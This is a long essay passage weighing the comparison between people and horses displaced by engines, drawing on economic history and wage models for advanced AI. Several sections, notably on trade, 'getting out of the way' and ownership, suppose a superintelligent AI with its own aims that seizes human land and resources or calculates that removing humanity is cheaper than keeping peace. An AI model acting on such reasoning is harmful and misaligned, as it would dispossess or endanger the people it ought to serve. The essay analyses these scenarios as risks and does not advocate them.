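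In his post on sunlight, Yudkowsky explains why being useful to a stronger party isn't enough to make it trade with you. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from your Oreo cookie, he won't pay you $77 for it, because he can buy the same cookie elsewhere for much less. A commenter on Grace's essay applied the same reasoning to human labour, using the example of an AI that pays people to pedal generators. The AI could explain the job, and some people would do it reliably, but pedalling would be a poor way to make electricity.

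An AI may need people to run mines and power stations until it has built machines that can do so, and that could take time even for a superintelligence. After that, people could sell only what machines can't supply, such as products the AI might value because a human made them. Economists also argue that, because of comparative advantage, a party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade. The central problem of the horse comparison is whether that gain would cover a person's upkeep.

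### When the land is worth more

Yudkowsky's other example is the European settlement of the Americas. He writes that Europeans could not always get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

The same example caused an argument on a forum, where a post against relying on comparative advantage listed Native Americans, alongside ants, among those with whom "we" had not traded much. A reader called this wildly mistaken. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, Massachusetts at times accepted wampum (Native American shell beads) as legal currency, and large parts of the United States were bought. The post's writer replied that the trade was still very minor compared with the theft.

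Stronger parties have traded with weaker ones, but trade has not always kept the weaker party safe. Cherokee hunters sold deerskins to British traders for much of the eighteenth century, and in 1838 American soldiers forced most of the Cherokee off their land. Van der Wal and colleagues, explaining why people and wolves no longer hunt together on the Great Plains, note that nineteenth-century settlers displaced or killed Indigenous people there. A long history of trade did not prevent any of this, and these things happened between humans, so no gap in intelligence was needed.

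Part of the explanation is that different Europeans wanted different things. Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay and keep hunting, but settlers who wanted to farm the same land needed them gone, and the number of settlers grew. So it matters a lot whether an AI system wants human work or the land and energy that people use. It could want both, and trade with us until the land and energy became worth more to it than our work.

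*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a numerical example of when an AI would try to seize a person's resources instead of trading. The person can make a hundred cat videos a day, and the AI can make vastly more with the same resources. If the world were going to last only one day, the AI would try to seize the resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. It would accept even lower odds if the future were longer or if it were more efficient. The post concludes that comparative advantage leads to trade if people already have guarantees against seizure, but otherwise does not make them any safer.

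### Getting out of the way

One of Grace's answers doesn't depend on human skill. Even a creature with no useful abilities can sometimes help a stronger party by moving out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. No machine can move out of the way for us, so this answer seems to avoid the objection that the stronger party could get the same help elsewhere with fewer resources.

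Commenters on her essay worked out what such an offer might be worth. If poisoning the ants in a house costs $20 and they would leave for $1, both sides gain from a deal. Any price between zero and $20 is better for both sides than poison. But the householder can carry out a threat to poison the ants and has little reason to pay much, since ants that believed the threat would leave for nothing. The offer becomes worthless once removing the ants costs less than the amount they need to leave.

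People would be in a weaker position than ants in one respect, because humanity would not come back once removed. A householder who poisons one colony may find another in the kitchen next summer, so a lasting agreement with ants would be worth paying for repeatedly. If peace with humanity costs $1 a year and removal costs $20 once, removal is cheaper for anyone who plans more than twenty years ahead, unless humanity provides something else in the meantime.

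The AI would also have to believe that people would keep the agreement. Some would take "leave or die" as an insult and turn to sabotage, even with no hope of winning. Honey hunters tolerate a bird that occasionally leads them to a snake, but an AI might be less tolerant of attacks on its power stations. Governments could restrain most of the saboteurs, which might be one of the more valuable services people could offer.

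Moving also requires free land to move to, as it did for the wood ants. An AI that wanted only a stretch of desert could probably clear it with less effort by asking people to leave than by fighting them, and they could agree without losing much.

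## Horses: what happened when engines arrived

Working horses lived on land and feed that their owners paid for, so unlike honeyguides, which can go back to living on insects if people stop working with them, they had nothing to fall back on. Still, for about two centuries after the first steam engines, people kept finding more work for horses.

### Canals and railways

England's main period of canal building began around 1750. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart, so some people predicted that transport would need far fewer horses. But canals made transport cheaper, and people shipped far more goods. It is hard to say whether the canal routes employed more horses than before, but demand for horses in the country as a whole held steady or grew.

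Railways were a more direct rival because they replaced horses on long journeys. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833, after the railway had opened. A coach owner wrote of "annihilation" in 1831, which was accurate for routes like this one.

Trains only go to stations, though, so horses still had to carry goods and passengers to and from them. Horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. This required an enormous growth in traffic. If a parcel that used to travel 30 miles by cart goes by train instead, with a mile by cart at each end, it needs only two miles of horse work. The route then needs fifteen times as many parcels to employ as many horses as before. The rapid growth of English towns probably also accounts for some of the rise.

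The number of American horses also grew, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026).

The railway engine took over one of the horse's jobs but created others that the engine couldn't do. The horse's fate changed when a later engine could do those jobs too. For the two-step test, this means the arrival of engines was not enough to doom the horse.

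### An engine for nearly every job

Motor vehicles replaced horses in towns first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates that the number of American horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

Farm work was harder for engines to take over. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge and resembled steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow open ground but could not work among growing crops or power a machine towed behind them. A farmer who bought one still needed horses for much of the year.

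The Farmall, which McCormick-Deering brought out in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate between rows of growing crops. It was also among the first with a power take-off, which carries the engine's power to the machine being towed. Smaller improvements also mattered. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling, a job horses had done until then. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer who had owned an early tractor, recalled that without better air filters his machines lost power and needed engine repairs within a year.

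Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. The economist Daniel Gross finds that tractors did not spread widely until they could do more kinds of work.

Yet in 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Another 19% had both, fewer than 5% had only a tractor, and the rest had neither. One reason is that the more versatile general-purpose tractors were new. They made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. The Depression had also slowed sales. Small farms had less land over which to spread the cost of a tractor, and they probably found it harder to borrow the money.

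Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed and to buy. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so each horse that a tractor replaced left more feed for the others. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. In one group of southern states, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved in five years because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. To reduce the supply of horses in California, Caterpillar dealers there shipped their trade-ins to the South. These lower prices could give southern farmers good reason to keep using horses.

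### How many horses disappeared

The most reliable figures come from Olmstead and Rhode, who draw on the agricultural census and other government statistics. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, a drop of about 89%. Olmstead and Rhode give no separate total for farm horses.

Albrecht's figure of 27.3 million for 1920 is higher than the peak for farm horses and mules, probably because it includes animals in towns. His figure of about 3 million for 1960 covers only farm horses and mules, so the two aren't quite comparable. In other accounts, the population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Both percentages are roughly right, though 85% is a little low for farm horses and mules.

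Olmstead and Rhode also estimate the pulling power on farms, which shows how the decline was spread over the decades:

| Year | Horsepower from animals | Tractors' share of farm horsepower | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 million | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 million | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 million | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 million | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 million | 97% | 72% (1959) |

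Tractors supplied most farm power by 1940, even though fewer than a quarter of farms had one. Larger farms tended to buy them first, and many owners ploughed their neighbours' land for a fee.

### Fewer foals

The number of horses fell mainly because fewer were born. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt to age three. They are tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another one. If it costs $100 to raise a colt and a grown horse sells for $80, a breeder loses $20 on every foal, and a farmer who needs a horse saves money by buying a grown one. They find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to horses by about 7% to 9%.

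Breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stud animals peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half of the million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the population. The animals already on farms kept working, and their average age rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935.

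Slaughter played a smaller part, at least at first. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms, and federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6%. The share rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but stayed below half. These figures leave out any animals that farmers killed themselves or sold to uninspected plants. Most of the horsemeat went into dog and cat food.

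Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor because they were fond of them, and Olmstead and Rhode think this attachment slowed the change. But a farmer could keep an old mare in the pasture until she died without paying to breed her again, so affection protected living horses much more than it kept up the number of foals. The number of horses followed their price so closely only because owners controlled breeding. Whether anyone could have such control over people is a political question.

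People still keep horses out of affection and for sport, though fewer than before. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) estimates that the United States has 6.65 million horses, about a quarter of the 1918 total for farm horses and mules. Most are for riding, competitions and racing. Each of these sectors has a total economic impact of about $37 billion, compared with $6.4 billion for traditional working horses.

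These horses can cost a lot to keep. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $10,000 per recreational horse on running costs in 2022, and that other owners spent about $1,700. When owners have less money, fewer foals are born. National breed registrations averaged 280,000 a year in the early 2000s, fell after the 2008 recession and reached a low of about 105,000 in 2019.

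### Whether the change was sudden

Decades ago, the economist Wassily Leontief used the horse to warn that machines might replace workers, but a more recent version of the comparison is mainly about speed. It comes from *Horses*, a five-minute talk whose text Andy Jones published in December 2025. Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He writes that progress in engines "was steady" but their "equivalence to horses was sudden". He says that steam engines got 20% better every decade for 200 years, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

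His second example is chess, where computers have gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 1985. He says a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later. A player who scores 90% is about 380 Elo points ahead, so the computer would have to gain about 760 points to reverse the result. At 50 points a year, that takes 15 years rather than ten, but the idea is sound. Steady progress can turn heavy losses into heavy wins in a small part of the whole period of improvement, because each extra point changes the result most when the two sides are nearly equal.

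Then he describes his own job, where in 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. In December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were asking him 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he says is a thousandth of his own cost. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects much less.

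According to Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the horsepower of farm animals fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950. A fall of about 90% took 42 years, from 1918 to 1960.

Jones also measures a different kind of progress from the one that replaced farm horses. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, by the economist Brad DeLong, collects figures showing that the efficiency of steam engines rose from 0.5% around 1750 to 20% by 1900. This is about 28% a decade, so Jones's rate is, if anything, low. But farmers replaced their horses only once petrol tractors such as the Farmall could work between crop rows and haul loads, which nobody could have predicted from the efficiency of steam engines.

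A chess program also has to be good at only one task, whereas a tractor had to match the horse separately at ploughing, cultivating, hauling and harvesting, and the point at which it paid for itself differed from farm to farm. Even if each change was quick, they came at different times, so the total number of horses fell slowly.

"Sudden" fits other parts of the record much better. The number of horses off farms fell by 89% between 1910 and 1925, faster than Jones claims for horses in general. Town horses mostly hauled things, so trucks and cars probably had fewer kinds of work to take over. Farm investment also changed quickly. Animals still supplied most of the power in use on farms in the mid-1920s, but from then on they made up only 15% to 30% of the new horsepower farmers added, except in the worst years of the Depression. In 1925, the number of foals already showed how far the change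 had gone, but the total number of horses did not. If AI replaces workers in a similar way, hiring may fall well before employment does.

AI may also replace workers faster than tractors replaced horses. Factories had to build each tractor, and a farmer had to find the money for it. Once Claude could answer the questions, it could answer all of them without a new machine for each employee it replaced. Jones's experience is weak evidence about the pace elsewhere, because it comes from a single task at the company that made the model, but it shows how short the overlap between people and AI can be.

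It also shows that demand can grow without helping the worker. When answers became cheap, people asked many more questions, much as canals led to more freight. But every extra barge needed a horse to tow it, while Claude could answer the extra questions by itself.

Jones points out that answering questions was only part of his job, so he still had other work to do. Many of the people whom tractors replaced could also do other work. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, about a quarter of the number then employed on farms. Farmhands could look for jobs in town that no tractor could do, but plough horses had no work to move to there because trucks and cars had already replaced the town's horses.

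## Horses: whether human work could earn less than it costs to live

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief warned that people, like horses, might run out of other work to move to. He wrote in 1982 that earlier machines had taken over physical work from people, but computers were taking over mental work, starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes the passage.

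Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used the horse to show that rising output per worker doesn't protect workers from being replaced. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 bushels every year while tractors gradually replace its horses. Output per horse is 100 bushels with ten horses and 500 with two, and it keeps rising until the last horse is gone. Leontief saw the same pattern in telephone exchanges. By 1979, a million long-distance calls needed only a few dozen operators, down from several thousand thirty years earlier, and calls per operator would peak when only one operator was left.

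Workers can try to keep their jobs by accepting less pay. Leontief thought that a drastic general pay cut would delay their replacement by machines but not prevent it, because the machines would keep improving. In 1983 he added that a farmer couldn't have put off buying a tractor by giving his horses fewer oats. Horses already received little more than their upkeep, so there was little left to cut.

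Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink the way the farm horse's had. Time's *The New Economy* printed a similar forecast from him and a former French finance minister's reply that people can adjust "unless they're asses".

So far the evidence favors the minister. American unemployment was above 10% when Leontief's 1982 essay came out, but it later fell to 5.5% or lower several times. Leontief was closer to the truth about inequality, according to Conversable Economist, since low-skilled workers did lose ground. His forecast failed for much the same reason as the coach owner's 1831 forecast, because computers in the 1980s, like early railway engines, could do only some of the work.

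### From horses to people

The argument needs four premises:

1. Machines become able to do every task that employers pay people for, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.
2. Competition from the machines lowers the value of a person's work.
3. That value falls below the person's upkeep.
4. Nothing else creates enough demand for people, such as a wish to have a human do the job.

If all four are true, an employer who wants only the work has no reason to pay a person enough to live on.

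Each premise passes question 1 of the two-step test. The first premise did not hold in the early decades of the railway, when engines could do only part of the work of horses, and horses prospered. If engines had stayed expensive, horses' work would have kept its value. If horses had cost almost nothing to keep, farmers could have gone on using them for odd jobs. People still keep horses for riding and racing because engines cannot meet that demand.

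### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer the argument with the principle of comparative advantage. A party has an absolute advantage in a good if it can produce more of it than another party from the same resources. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to produce one more unit. A party that is worse at producing everything can still have a comparative advantage in something, so it can gain from trade.

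Tim H, an economist who writes on the forum LessWrong, worked out why this didn't help horses. In his example, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

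The farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and sells any spare capacity as hauling. A tractor working alone spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor finishes ploughing in two-fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles. So the horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul by itself. That is the gain from specializing, and whether it is enough depends on prices. The ones below are invented, and they leave out the tractor's fuel:

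| Price of hauling | What the horse adds per day | Horse's upkeep per day | Result of keeping the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents a ton-mile | $1.00 | 60 cents | Farmer gains 40 cents |
| 4 cents a ton-mile | 40 cents | 60 cents | Farmer loses 20 cents |
| 4 cents a ton-mile, feed at half price | 40 cents | 45 cents | Farmer loses 5 cents |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in every row. The farmer can use it to decide which job to give a horse, but not whether to have one.

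The last row assumes that feed makes up half the cost of the horse's upkeep. Hay fell to half its 1910 price by 1930, but a horse also needed a stable and somebody's time. Tim H concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, because AI might make housing and care cheaper as well as food. People's work could then lose much of its value and still cover their upkeep.

Yudkowsky uses the same point against people who expect comparative advantage to protect us from a superintelligence. He starts with a textbook case of two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though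 Freedonia makes both goods faster.

Now suppose that the Sylvanians need all of that food to stay alive. If they can work up to 48 hours, trade saves them. If they can work only 40, they starve, even though trade cuts the work they need to do by five hours. Yudkowsky objects that the textbook case assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. He writes that it isn't always profitable to give horses enough hay to live on, so they can still end up in glue factories. Most American horses had a gentler end, since their owners mainly stopped breeding them, but this was also because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

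The upkeep of people living beside a superintelligence would include the sunlight and land they use. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more of what a superintelligence values from the same amount of sunlight than it could itself.

This shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living, but not that human work will earn less than it costs to live. Several economists have given reasons to think it won't.

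### New tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) answer Leontief in *The Race Between Machine and Man* by arguing that people differ from horses because people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks.

Their model arranges tasks from the simplest to the most complex. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, while inventors add new, more complex ones, each replacing the simplest task still in use. Suppose machines do the simplest 40 of 100 tasks and people do the other 60. Engineers then automate 10 more, which leaves people with 50. If 10 new tasks for people then replace the 10 simplest, people are back to 60. As long as invention keeps pace with automation, people can keep a steady share of income while machines continue to take over old tasks.

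The model also tends to restore the balance between automation and the creation of new work for people. A burst of automation makes human labour cheaper, so inventors gain less by replacing workers and more by finding new things for them to do.

Acemoglu and Restrepo support this with data on American job titles. Employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and about half of that came from the extra growth of occupations with new job titles. In 2000, around 70% of software developers had new job titles.

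But Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also allows for an outcome they compare to Leontief's "horse equilibrium". If machines stay cheap enough relative to wages, inventors have too little reason to create tasks for people, and machines end up doing everything.

Railways also created new work for horses, but it was still pulling loads, and engines took over most of it once they could pull a cart through a town. People, by contrast, have been able to move to different kinds of work. The model assumes that this will continue, and history supports that assumption for machines that engineers design for one job at a time. When a new task appeared, people did it until somebody built a machine that could. If a superintelligence could learn a new task as quickly as a person, there would no longer be a period when only people could do the work.

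### Substitutes that are not perfect

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, accepts that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee good wages, but thinks people differ from horses in other ways. One is that AI is not a perfect substitute for human labour. A perfect substitute replaces another input at the same rate in every task, so an AI that replaced ten software engineers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. An AI worth a thousand engineers but only two economists isn't a perfect substitute. Even workers with and without a college degree are not perfect substitutes for each other. Engines, by contrast, were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything, he says.

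The history of the tractor doesn't fit that last claim, since early models could do some farm jobs but not others. Even at the end, there is no reason to think a tractor replaced the same number of horses at every job. In Tim H's example, the tractor is worth five horses at ploughing and ten at hauling, so it is not a perfect substitute, but the farmer still gets rid of the horse once hauling by tractor is cheap. Buyers choose whichever option costs less for the job, so the ratio can vary between tasks as long as the machine is cheaper at each of them.

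When AI is an imperfect substitute for human workers, people have something to specialize in. Tabarrok argues that more AI then raises the amount a person can produce, because the person's work frees AI for the tasks it does best. He admits that pay may still fall if prices drop faster than output rises. For example, a translator who produces ten times as many pages with AI, at a twentieth of the old price per page, earns half as much as before.

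He expects technology and investment to make up for this. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still earn a living because each one now grows so much more of it. Unlike a horse, a farmer can drive a tractor. This seems to me the most important difference between people and horses in his essay, but it leaves open how fast the tools that help people have to improve.

### A race between two technologies

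Tim H suggested a small model of that question. The economy can make its one product in two ways. People can make it using machines, or machines can make it alone. With the usual assumption that labour earns two-thirds of the income in the first kind of production, total output is

*H* × *L*^(2/3) × *M*^(1/3) + *R* × *N*

Here *L* is the number of workers, *M* is the machinery they use, and *N* is the machinery that runs without them. *H* is the quality of the technology that assists people, and *R* is the quality of full automation.

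Owners put their machinery wherever it earns most. As *R* rises, a machine can earn more on its own, so owners will equip a worker only if the equipment earns at least as much that way. Workers end up with fewer tools. When the owners have finished moving their machinery about, the wage is proportional to *H*^(3/2) ÷ *R*^(1/2), which means that approximately

wage growth = 1.5 × growth of *H* − 0.5 × growth of *R*

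Wages hold steady if *H*, the technology that assists people, improves one-third as fast as *R*, the technology that fully automates work. If *H* improves by 2% a year and *R* by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year. If *H* improves by 4% and *R* still improves by 10%, wages rise by about 1% a year.

With a fall of 2% a year, workers who start out earning five times their upkeep reach the threshold after 80 to 90 years. With full automation improving at 20% a year, it takes about 25 years. The horse's position was worse because the technology that helped horses pull things probably improved very little between 1910 and 1960, while tractors kept getting better.

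The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that machines can already make everything without people, and that there is enough machinery for some of it to run that way. Buyers don't care who made the product. The number of workers is fixed, they all find jobs at whatever wage the market sets, and owners can move machinery freely between the two kinds of production. Land and energy never run short, and both technologies improve at constant rates. Nobody has measured either rate, and the 2% and 10% are only examples.

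*H* could also fall. After cities rebuilt their streets for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse, horses were less useful for getting around than they had been in 1900. Someone whose job is mostly dealing with colleagues might similarly become less useful if nearly all those colleagues were AI systems that worked far faster than a person could read.

### Where the savings go

The toy model has only one product, so nobody in it can spend the savings from automation on something else. Tabarrok thinks that in reality people will. Google made research much cheaper, and people have spent most of the gain on restaurants and healthcare, where most of the cost is somebody's time, and little of it on Google. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly observes that machines replaced most farm workers, yet the companies that make the machines receive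 only a tiny share of what people spend.

Albrecht bases his whole case on the argument that human labour could become obsolete in the strictest sense, as horses' labour did, only if no dollar anyone spends paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. The money spent on a cup of coffee goes to the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the farmer. All of those jobs would have to disappear, along with the human jobs behind every other product.

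He then supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, leaving 15% of spending on things such as elder care, surgery and live performance. If at least 30% of the money spent on those goes to workers, labour's share of all income is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but that holds only if the 15% and the 30% are right, and he chose both for illustration. He also says that a smaller share can be worth more if total income grows. If labour's share fell from 60% to 4.5%, output would have to grow by a factor of about 13 to keep total pay the same. That would take nearly 90 years at 3% growth a year, or 27 years at 10%. If the share fell faster than output grew, workers would lose income in the meantime.

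Keeping pay above upkeep is easier than keeping it steady. If upkeep is a fifth of average pay today, total pay could fall by 80% and still cover it, provided that the number of workers didn't change and the money was spread evenly. Output would then need to grow only about 2.7-fold for a 4.5% share to cover upkeep. But an even spread is unlikely, and most of that share could go to a few famous singers and athletes.

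Albrecht offers several kinds of evidence that people will keep spending money on human work. American consumers spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. He cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts and changing prices for much less. In one experiment, people valued a human-made artwork 44% more when others couldn't have it, compared with 21% more for an AI-made one. He also finds that industries that buy a lot of software pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in industries that buy little. This is weaker evidence, since industries may buy software because they employ many office workers.

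In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for. This amounts to denying the last of the four premises. People would be like horses kept for riding, except that demand for people might be far greater.

Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), gives this view a careful defence before arguing against it. He imagines that a person's satisfaction is

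10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this person hardly seems devoted to human company. But extra machine goods soon add almost nothing. With *L* fixed at 1, labour receives about 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Labour wins because it stays scarce when everything else is plentiful.

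Trammell objects that machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually spend all their money on songs, since nobody wants endless horses, cheese and yurts. People didn't, because inventors came up with cars and telephones, which no quantity of yurts could replace. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. Its recipe stayed the same, but hundreds of other drinks came along. An advanced AI could invent new goods much faster than people have, and each would compete with human services for money.

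They would also compete for time. Someone who spends the evening at a concert can't spend it doing something else. Trammell argues that if AI-made entertainment became good enough, people might not go to the concert even if the ticket were free.

Imas has debated this with Trammell, who doubts that the spending habits of today's rich show how everyone will spend once they are rich, because the rich of the future will have different goods to choose from. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income could not have shown us how an American on $40,000 spends money now. His argument seems right, and it makes Albrecht's historical evidence less reassuring, but it does not show that demand for human services will disappear. Trammell allows that no invention may ever replace a footballer like Messi.

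Trammell's argument is also about labour's share of income, not wages. He says that in the simplest models wages rise even as labour's share falls towards zero, although he thinks wages could fall to zero too. So someone can accept his argument about Coca-Cola and still expect people to earn a living.

The larger problem with this whole line of argument is that it depends on humans having money to spend. Tabarrok says he assumes that humans will own the AIs. The horse comparison, like the other two, concerns an AI that has its own aims and more power than humans. If it also controlled most of the wealth, the future of elder care and live music would depend on how much human customers had left to spend.

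### When machines outnumber workers

Matthew Barnett, who doubted that analogies can establish much about AI, reaches a conclusion close to Leontief's without using horses. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can take a human worker's place in every task, physical work and future tasks included. Adding such systems to the economy is like adding workers. He uses a standard formula for output:

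*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

*L* is labour, now human and artificial together, *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. Competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*. Since *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers wages unless *K* or *A* grows enough to compensate.

With illustrative values of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, wages fall by about two-thirds if the labour force grows 100-fold while factories and roads grow only 10-fold. If both grow 100-fold, wages still fall by 37%, because *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. The remaining 0.1 represents land and other things that investment cannot increase. Technology would have to improve by nearly 60% to offset the 37% fall.

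Barnett thinks technology may well improve enough to keep wages up for many years, especially if AI systems do the research, but he doubts it can do so forever. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy will hold wages down, as it did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution.

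In those centuries wages had a floor. If they fell below what people needed to live, people died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. AGI would remove that floor, because machines could replace the people who had died. Wages could then fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work. Similarly, the value of horses didn't recover when their numbers fell, because farmers bought tractors instead.

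Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses that allow for laws protecting human workers and customers who prefer them. He notes that the estimates concern only wages, since people may have other income.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion from a similar starting point. Restrepo, who had answered Leontief by pointing to new tasks, here assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. But average wages in his model stay above their pre-AGI level. Output grows in proportion to computing power, and no shortage like that of land in Barnett's argument limits it.

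So the forecast depends heavily on whether something scarce limits the economy, and on whether people need that same thing to live. Tractors ran on petrol, so they did not compete with horses for hay. AI might compete with people more directly, because it needs energy and land for its machines. Barnett points out that enough AI systems could drive up the price of land until food became expensive. Someone whose wage stayed the same could then earn less than it costs to live.

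### What employment figures can tell us so far

Some evidence suggests that AI is affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But they did not find widespread displacement, and in September 2026 Wu reported no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. Employment in exposed jobs could be lower without a spike in unemployment if young people who miss out on those jobs take different ones, as many farmhands did.

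Pay matters more here than employment, because the horse argument is about what work is worth. Hampole and colleagues (2025) and Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in occupations exposed to AI up to 2024, although firms were hiring fewer beginners.

Weak hiring before any large fall in employment fits the history of horses, in which fewer foals were born before the total number of horses fell. But hiring also weakens when firms adjust to an ordinary new technology and then find other uses for people. Both sides would expect roughly these figures at this stage, so we can't use them to decide which side is right.

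Several more years of steady wages might not settle the question either. When a product needs many different tasks and one can't make up for another, automating most of them makes human work on the rest more valuable. Wages can stay high until machines take over nearly all the tasks, and then fall. Horse transport in England grew up to 1901, and a forecast based on that growth would have been badly wrong about the next fifty years.

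New jobs would be more informative. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, tasks that didn't exist five years ago should go mainly to people, at least at first. Horses never had this advantage, and people would be losing it if employers began giving most new tasks to AI from the start.

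## Horses: what property and votes would change

People whose work doesn't cover their living costs can still live on money from other sources, as children, pensioners and landlords do now. So the horse comparison involves two separate claims: that machines will take people's jobs, and that people will then become much fewer or much poorer.

For horses, the second claim followed from the first because owners paid for the feed and decided which mares to breed. To reach the same conclusion about people, the argument needs a fifth premise, the ownership premise: people who lose their economic use have no other claim on resources and do not control their own upkeep and reproduction.

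The horse comparison passes question 1 of the two-step test. Suppose each of the 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms in 1918 had owned the three acres that fed it, about 80 million acres in all, and had chosen when to breed. Tractors would still have put them out of work, but they would still have had food. A farmer who wanted their land would have had to buy it or drive them off.

Question 2 is harder. No one can legally own people today, but slavery shows that the law can make people property, as it does horses. Even if horses had owned land, they would have needed someone else to enforce their rights, because horses can't sue.

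### People who own the machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses horses in "Of Horses and Men", a section of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the website Afflictor reprints in part. He warns that if wages fell below subsistence, people would face "starvation and death", not just pay cuts. His figures for American horses, about 26 million in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, make the collapse look faster than it was.

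Bostrom points out that people, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically. Owners of capital receive roughly 30% of the world's income and workers the other 70%. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners, and total income could be vastly larger. Humanity could then be very rich without earning any wages, if humans still owned the capital. A government that people controlled could also tax the owners and pay everyone else a pension.

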